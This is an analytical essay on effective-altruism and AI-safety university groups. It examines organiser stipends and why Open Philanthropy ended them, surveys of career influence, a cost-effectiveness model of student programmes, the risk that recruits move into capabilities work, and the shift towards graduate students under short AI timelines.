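Members had once been uncomfortable with expensive restaurants, but groups now paid for weekly dinners and free retreats for students. Rosenfeld had begun to hear more objections to the spending than to the movement's ideas, and some came from committed members. The spending especially confused newcomers who cared about global poverty. They learned that about $5,000 could save a life, and then that the movement had more money than it could spend well.

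A first-year student who reads a free book and becomes curious about longtermism finds that anyone who starts a longtermist group can get a salary and trips to conferences around the world. No other student society offers anything like it. The student therefore has little reason to look hard for flaws in longtermism, and good reason to stay even after finding one. Several organisers told Rosenfeld that they were unconvinced by longtermism but went where the money was. Longtermist projects also produce little feedback, so someone who has talked themselves into a mistake may not find out for years.

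Another forum writer was more worried about people who wanted only the money. The writer thought the movement could bear losing half its money to them, and with it half its effect, but feared they would also promote one another and hide information that might expose them. Honest members would find this unpleasant and leave, until hardly any remained. The evidence was thin, mostly second-hand remarks about how easy it was to get free things by saying the right words. Commenters replied that funders rejected many applicants and that nobody could keep getting grants without results.

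That reply is less reassuring for student groups, whose results are hard to measure. When Open Philanthropy launched its fellowships for organisers, it said that it expected higher pay to attract some people who did not share its goals, and that it had limited time to check applicants. By then it had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers it had assessed directly, or 60%. It was turning people down, but the figure doesn't show how many of the 47 were only pretending to share its goals.

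A former organiser who commented on Banerjee's post was sure that claiming to prioritise AI safety would bring in money from the Centre for Effective Altruism, but refused to lie. Nobody tested this belief, but it suggests another way to lose people. Honest dissenters will not apply if they think only one opinion will get them funded, even if the funder would have been happy to support them.

Others thought thrift also drove people away. The movement's reluctance to spend had put off one early member, to whom it looked like a wish to seem altruistic rather than to work out what would help most. Someone with hiring experience said candidates asked why such important work did not pay above the market rate more often than they asked why it paid so much. Open Philanthropy had also heard of promising people who turned to other work after low offers.

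Harvard's EA group surveyed participants anonymously after a retreat in spring 2022, asking them to rate from 1 to 10 how uncomfortable the spending had made them. Eighteen people answered. The mean was 3.1, the median was 3, and the most common answer was 1. Nobody suggested spending less next time, and several proposed additions that would have cost more. One person answered 9 but praised the planning, asked for daily Covid tests and rated their desire to be part of the community 9 as well. The organiser who reported the results thought this person had probably read the scale backwards. If so, the corrected mean is about 2.7.

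The spending evidently did not upset many people at the retreat. But they had all accepted a free trip, as the organiser acknowledged, and the students most likely to object had probably stayed at home. *Bad Omens* described the same problem. The group could only survey the people it had not put off.

### What organisers earned

Banerjee called his own pay "an outrageous amount of money" but did not say how much it was. Open Philanthropy offered undergraduates in the United States $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work, with part-time pay in proportion to hours. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours, that is $22.50 to $40 an hour. Most of its grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less. At 15 hours a week, a student would have earned about $16,900 to $30,000 over 50 weeks, or about $10,100 to $18,000 if they worked only during 30 weeks of term.

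The Washington Post story, as the Anchorage Daily News reprinted it, reported that undergraduate leaders got up to $80,000 a year and $14,500 towards health insurance, and that their groups could spend up to $100,000. It did not mention that part-time organisers got less. The $80,000 was the top of the full-time band, and only full-time organisers received the insurance money. Open Philanthropy's page listed common group expenses of $2,000 to $40,000. A reader who took $80,000 as typical would have overestimated most organisers' pay by at least $50,000.

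Even the correct figures were high for a student job. Banerjee suggested paying organisers according to need or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour. A commenter from Haverford College in Pennsylvania knew of only one club there that paid its leaders, an environmental committee, and they earned the ordinary campus wage of $9 to $10 an hour. Open Philanthropy later cut the top of its undergraduate pay range by about a third.

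| Rate | Pay per hour | 15 hours a week for 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Original undergraduate band | $22.50–$40 | $16,900–$30,000 |
| Later undergraduate band | $21–$27 | $15,750–$20,250 |
| Banerjee's suggestion | $15 | $11,250 |
| Haverford campus wage | $9–$10 | $6,750–$7,500 |

Claire Zabel had defended higher pay with a rough calculation when Open Philanthropy launched the programme. She was fairly confident that raising an organiser's rate from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it increased the chance of a very strong group, rather than a middling one, by five percentage points. At 15 hours a week for 50 weeks, the rise costs $11,250 a year. On average, it would take twenty such rises, costing $225,000, to get one more very strong group. Zabel thought a middling group might have less than half as many strong members, so the funder must have valued those extra members very highly.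 She called the higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years, and did not claim to know that it would have this effect.

Organisers disagreed about whether paying them worked. Banerjee said that being paid had not made him take the job more seriously, and he suspected the same of others, most of whom he thought came from wealthy families. Another organiser had felt guilty about unpaid organising taking time from other work, and at least doubled the time they spent organising once the funding came. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, reported that in the foundation's surveys, pay on average increased hours and motivation by a substantial though not enormous amount, and that a few people could not have organised without it. The surveys relied on recipients' own accounts, which may have been biased in favour of the funding.

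### Why the pay stopped

The same surveys helped to end the scheme. Organisers said other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning them. After December 2024, Open Philanthropy accepted no new applications for undergraduate stipends, although it kept paying for food, retreats and other group expenses. Rose called the decision difficult and cited Rosenfeld's warning about organisers having to defend spending in their first conversations with newcomers. The change covered AI safety groups as well as EA groups, although Zabel had expected pay to look more natural in an AI safety group.

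One critic of the decision objected that cutting a cost-effective grant to look frugal wastes money, and that organisers would now have to explain why a club devoted to cost-effectiveness had ignored it. Another commenter replied that paid students may do more work without being better value, and that paying them makes it harder for the group to appeal to altruism. The reply is persuasive because the organisers' main job was to win people over. If their pay puts newcomers off, it is less cost-effective than the extra hours suggest.

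The case for paying poorer students is stronger. McCurdy had held several part-time jobs at university, and pay allowed her to spend that time on her group instead. When Open Philanthropy announced the change, one organiser said that a part-time grant had mattered most in getting a group started, and feared that only well-off students could now do the same. A commenter cited a survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid jobs, working an average of 14.5 hours a week. Many funded organisers gave about as much time to their groups, and few students could manage both on top of a degree.

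Paying only those who needed it, at the campus wage, would have answered most of the objections. McCurdy was sympathetic but said need was hard to track, so the Centre for Effective Altruism had instead given its own stipends only to organisers who asked for them. Rose's announcement made no exception for poorer undergraduates.

Neither funder now has a standard programme that pays undergraduates to run groups. Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* lists the old programme as closed since July 2025 and refers EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism and AI safety groups to Kairos. The Centre's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* offered mentoring but no stipend in its autumn 2026 round. Its *Group Support Grants* cannot pay for anyone's time and are $400 to $1,500 a year by default. However, the Centre took over the salaries of two full-time organisers in 2024.

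When Kairos took over Open Philanthropy's AI safety groups, it offered each group $500 to start with and more once a budget was agreed. Only selected graduate students could receive a stipend. Even so, the number of organisers in its programme has grown from 15 to more than 100 a semester since 2024. Part of that growth must come from the groups it took over and from the surge of interest in AI, but the lack of pay has not stopped undergraduates from becoming organisers. Kairos now has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work across all its programmes, and plans to use some of it to fund regional organisers who would each support several groups.

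## Did the groups find talent that would otherwise have been missed?

A defender of the groups can agree with much of this criticism and still think the recruiting was worthwhile. If a student spends a year persuading one equally able friend to work on AI safety for life, the field gains a whole career from one year of effort. Asya Bergal makes this argument for recruiting and training in general in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal, who works at Coefficient Giving, accepts that the argument depends on how easily anyone can change a talented person's plans. The main evidence that student groups can change those plans is a survey.

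### The 2023 survey

In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had shaped their careers. Some were at AI companies or AI safety organisations, and others were promising people at the start of their careers. One open-ended question asked for their four most important influences. Of 329 people, 82 (25%) named a university group. 80,000 Hours came next with 20%, followed by EA conferences with 12% and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, with 11%.

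University groups came first partly because the funder put every group in the world into one category but gave each writer a separate one. Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander received 101 mentions in total. Some people probably named two or three of these writers, but a single category for books and blogs could still have ranked above the student groups.

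Bergal acknowledges bigger problems. Open Philanthropy found its respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, and people may have thought of the programmes it funded because it was the one asking. The answers also mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. HAIST had barely started by then, and Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more people reached AI safety through effective altruism than directly. The published table does not separate EA groups from AI safety groups, so the 82 answers are probably evidence mainly for EA groups, the kind Banerjee criticised.

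Even a perfect sample of people in the field could not show what would have happened without the groups. Suppose twelve students at some university would have gone into AI safety without any group. A group opens and nine of them join it. The other three are put off by it and choose other careers, while the group wins over four students who would never have considered the field. A later survey finds thirteen people from that university, and all of them name the group as an influence. The group has added a net one person, and the three it put off are not in the sample.

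Bergal asked several people in jobs that seemed important what they thought would have happened without the groups, and admits to hand-picking the examples. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, thought HAIST was "probably fairly counterfactual", and said the same of a conversation with Redwood's chief executive in a hot tub at a HAIST and MAIA retreat. Gabriel Wu, now on OpenAI's alignment staff, said that HAIST's students kept prompting him to apply for things and made sure he did not get lost along the way. Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for technical AI safety, said that meeting the existing community at Harvard turned his vague intention into a plan.

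All three started out with some interest in advanced AI or extinction risk. Kaufman had long thought superintelligence would be frightening if anyone built it. Wu was going to weekly dinners about extinction before Harvard had a formal AI safety group. Nadeau had decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but did not know that anyone was working on making it go well. Catherine Brewer, who came through Oxford's EA group, reported taking AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner because of friends there, which then led to a summer fellowship. These accounts are good evidence that groups found people who were already inclined to worry about AI and got them into jobs sooner, or into jobs they might have missed, but much weaker evidence that groups created the interest.

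### Putting a number on a student group

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tried to estimate the counterfactual effect directly. Its *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) models an expensive group at a top university, similar to HAIST, MAIA or Stanford's group.

The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning who is at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less. A professor's year counts as ten of a scientist's, and an engineer's or PhD student's counts as a tenth. The model multiplies these weights for each of the next 60 years, adjusts for the chance that the person leaves AI, and adds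 up the years. It then subtracts the total expected without the programme.

The Center's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would start work in two years and continue until year 60, which makes 58 years. Without the programme, their research would have no relevance to safety, so there is nothing to subtract:

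10 students × 0.02 × 58 years = 11.6 units

That is 58 units per $1 million. The example assumes that a year of research in 2080 is as useful as one today, but the full model does not make this assumption or most of the others. For the student group, the Center began with 180 units. It changed this to 170 after estimating which careers the students would enter, then raised it to 980 after adjusting for their ability and, above all, for how far the group would move them towards relevant research. Allowing for productivity, people leaving AI and the lower value of later work then cut the figure to 50.

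| Use of the money | Cost | Units | Units per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| A strong scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Student group, if the benefit is half as large | $350,000 | 25 | 71 |
| A strong PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| The Center's own summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |

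The stipends in the first row pay undergraduates to do research, not to run groups. The scientist's 84 units in a single year depend on two assumptions in the model, that the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and that the money moves them from irrelevant work to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. By this measure, the group's new members together would add about as much over their whole careers as the scientist does in seven months.

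The figure is so low mainly because the model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, so work done ten years from now counts for about 11% of the same work today. In the simple example, the discount reduces each student's 58 years to about 2.9, and the ten students' combined output from 11.6 units to 0.57. The Center's reason for the discount is that new research fields often grow exponentially, so a person who joins a year earlier can influence many of those who follow. It thought even 30% was plausible, and that an early arrival of advanced AI would raise the rate further.

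The result therefore depends heavily on PhD students. Other things being equal, a member who starts research five years sooner than another is worth about three times as much. The last set of adjustments cut the estimate for the student group, which includes PhD students, by a factor of about 20, compared with about 50 for the summer course and the undergraduate stipends. The model also assigns higher ability to the group's PhD students than to its undergraduates. A group of only undergraduates would score well below 140. Someone who thinks the most useful safety research must wait for more advanced AI would choose a lower discount rate, and at very low rates the student group falls to joint last of the four student programmes.

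The Center called its inputs "first-pass guesses", most of them "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought". Two reasonable views about which research is relevant could give results that differ a thousandfold. A much smaller error would also affect the comparison. If the benefit were half the estimate, the group would still do twice as well as funding a PhD student, but less than half as well as funding the scientist.

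The Center describes no input for harm in its model. The model leaves out students whom the group puts off, and it counts a student who goes on to make AI more powerful as zero rather than as a loss. It also counts other careers as zero, because it measures only technical safety research. One commenter on Bergal's post had met dozens of people who seemed to be under pressure to work on AI whatever their experience, and asked whether anyone was counting the good they would have done elsewhere. This model does not count it. The model is a good guide to which guesses matter most, but it is poor evidence that any real group was worth its cost.

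### Career plans in British Columbia

At the University of British Columbia's group, Lucy and Josh surveyed participants anonymously after the first and last sessions of a technical introductory course. They asked participants to rate how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The mean rating was 3.41 in the first survey, which had 22 responses, and 3.69 in the last, which had 16. The median was 3.5 both times.

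The small rise in the mean may have come entirely from people leaving. The 22 answers in the first round add up to about 75 points, and the 16 in the last round to about 59. The mean would have risen by the same amount if the 16 people who stayed had given the same answers both times and the six who left had averaged 2.7 at the start. The survey was anonymous, so the founders could not match the answers to check.

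However, an average is a bad way to detect the effect that defenders expect, which is that a course completely changes the plans of a few people rather than slightly changing everybody's. One student whose answer rose by four points would add 0.25 to a mean of 16 answers, which is nearly all of the observed change. The survey also covered only one course in the group's first year, and Josh suggested that people often need months or years of exposure to absorb the arguments about AI risk. About seven former participants in the group now work in AI safety; the founders had hoped for at least four within two years. Josh guessed that the group had helped cause at least some of these moves into the field.

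He had still expected more, because he hoped students thought so little about their careers that strong arguments alone would redirect many of them. The group twice invited students on the course to do short projects. Nobody completed one the first time, and two people turned up the second time, though that was the week before final exams. One of his explanations was that paid jobs in the field are scarce, and another was that Vancouver has no significant AI safety organisation. Harvard's group was able to introduce Kaufman to his future employer at a retreat, and other groups would find that much harder to copy than a reading list.

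### Recruits who speed up AI

HAIST's founders acknowledged in 2022 that students they introduced to AI might later help build harmful systems. As a precaution, they intended their engineering training for students who had already taken a course covering the dangers. Such a course could teach students about the risks, but a graduate who understands them may still take a job making AI more capable because safety jobs are hard to get. People in the field have described graduates applying for both kinds of job at the same time.

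The best figures on this come from MATS, a research training programme that several of the people in Bergal's examples attended. A commenter on Bergal's post quoted an analysis of MATS alumni in which 49% worked or interned on alignment and control, 29% did alignment research independently, and 1.4% worked on AI capabilities. Leaving out the independent researchers, the ratio of safety to capabilities is about 35 to 1. Someone from MATS then gave a ratio of 8 to 1, from data that tracked alumni over time. The two counts may define the jobs differently, but the gap could also mean that people move into capabilities work later in their careers. MATS is also selective, so students who take one campus course and then look for a job in AI might split quite differently.

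Whether 8 to 1 is good enough depends on how much each kind of researcher matters. The same person from MATS guessed that one typical new safety researcher could make up for as many as 100 typical capabilities researchers, because so many people already work on capabilities. If so, the risk is trivial. Another commenter doubted that the two kinds of work separate cleanly, because research that makes present-day AI systems more reliable also makes them more useful. Some safety researchers might therefore do harm by speeding up progress without solving the safety problem for much more powerful systems.

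A harsher critic pointed out that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was, loosely speaking, a result of earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk. The critic thought that, if those companies count, such efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far. Bergal replied that anyone who blames these efforts for the companies must also credit them for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk, without which the world would face the same dangers with less awareness of them. Bergal also thought that any acceleration from now on would be small, given how much money and interest AI attracts from elsewhere. The second reply is stronger for student groups, because none of the three companies was founded because of a campus group of 2022. A few extra graduates also make little difference to an industry of this size, although it is competing for them too.

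### The groups in 2025 and 2026

HAIST and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) have grown a great deal since March 2023, when HAIST had 35 members. MAIA alone now reports more than 300 active members, over 1,300 people in its Slack workspace and 43 papers by members and alumni. Members get free computing power and an office that is open at all hours. The introductory course takes eight weeks and requires no background in AI. MAIA advertised technical puzzles in 2022, but now describes itself more bluntly as a club for people "worried about human extinction due to AI". Its faculty adviser is the MIT professor Max Tegmark. At Harvard, AISST (2024) reported that its members had released more than 24 technical papers and works on governance in one summer, many with substantial contributions from undergraduates.

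This is a lot of research for student clubs, and it shows that they do more than talk. But it is hard to tell how much of it the groups caused. MAIA accepts members from outside MIT who already have experience in AI safety, and an able student at either university could probably have found a laboratory to work in. The groups may have influenced what students researched more often than whether they became researchers.

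Georgia Tech's organisers reported that their introductory course drew over 160 applications in 2024–25 and ran in 16 groups of six to eight students. According to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, more than 90% of their organisers and engaged members had taken the course, but fewer than 20% of those who took it became engaged members. The 90% figure makes the course look almost indispensable, but like the 2023 survey it counts only people who stayed. As a share of everyone who enrolled, so few became engaged members that the course looks more like a rough filter. The organisers also estimated that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them had no previous exposure to technical research. The others were already on their way into research of some kind, so the group could add a reason to choose AI safety. Georgia Tech says that the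 group's alumni have gone to Anthropic, RAND, the evaluation group METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

Funders still believe the groups are valuable. When Open Philanthropy handed its AI safety groups to Kairos in 2025, it said its view of their value had not changed. Kairos's *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025) describes a programme that combines money for the groups with mentorship for their organisers. By Kairos's count, the programme supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025. It also offers experienced organisers money without the mentorship.

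Kairos is now funding the AI Safety Seeding Initiative (2026), led by Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog, to start groups at universities where no student has thought of starting one. The initiative found that only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States had an AI safety group. Its staff search LinkedIn, Reddit and Discord for possible founders, ask the public for referrals ("Have a low bar"), and interview candidates about their commitment to the mission, knowledge, initiative and free time. They then help founders with the website, the strategy and the application to Pathfinder, and may do some of the organising themselves.

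Chin and Rodskog cite the 2023 survey without its caveats. They also point to the success of the groups at MIT, Harvard and Berkeley, but those groups had access to unusual students, money and employers, and began with people who already wanted a group. A group that outsiders persuaded people to start at a university with no interested professors may do no better than the one in Vancouver. The initiative could, however, produce better evidence than any so far by recording how many students from each university on its list apply to research programmes before and after a group opens, and comparing the results with universities where it found no founder. This would give at least a rough estimate of what a group adds.

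### Undergraduates or graduate students?

Many organisers now think recruits may have little time left to become useful. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025), which draws on a workshop for organisers that January, argues that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote jobs. It therefore advises groups to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a real contribution within two or three years. It also advises them to send professors funding opportunities, invite them to events and visit the office hours of those who do not answer emails. For technically able students who would need longer, it suggests considering AI governance, where there is less to learn first.

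Georgia Tech's organisers similarly thought that a good first-year undergraduate needs at least two years to become employable in the industry, while most graduate students only need to redirect their research. For 2025–26 they planned to advertise less to undergraduates and approach more graduate students and university decision-makers. The Center for AI Safety's model also supports this shift. But organisers at the 2024 workshop were very confident that graduate students were hard to attract.

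Several people disputed that undergraduates take longer to contribute. One commenter on the short-timelines essay said that people with little experience had often done some of the best work in AI safety, and expected undergraduates to look more promising over two years. Bergal had often seen people, including some university students, go from first involvement to useful work in less than a year. An organiser at the University of Chicago was less optimistic about speed, and said a first research project might save a beginner a year on a path that still takes three or more. In the organiser's view, such projects make sense mainly if transformative AI is at least five years away. The organiser thought it probably was, but admitted that this belief might be shaping the argument.

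A commenter on Bergal's post who expected transformative AI in 2028 guessed that half of the people who started on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Another replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that explaining the situation to the public and to governments matters more. If that is right, a graduate student's head start in machine learning matters less than the organisers assume, and they may be undervaluing students with other skills, such as a second-year history student who writes well.

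Organisers also have their own careers to consider. According to the short-timelines essay, the most valuable careers to come out of these groups have often been those of the people who ran them. It advises organisers not to give up full-time research to run a club. One former organiser wrote in reply that much of the time they spent founding a college group had been a mistake, because their direct work since then had achieved far more. The Center for AI Safety's model values organisers' hours at their wages, which greatly undervalues the time of someone who could have become a good researcher a year sooner.
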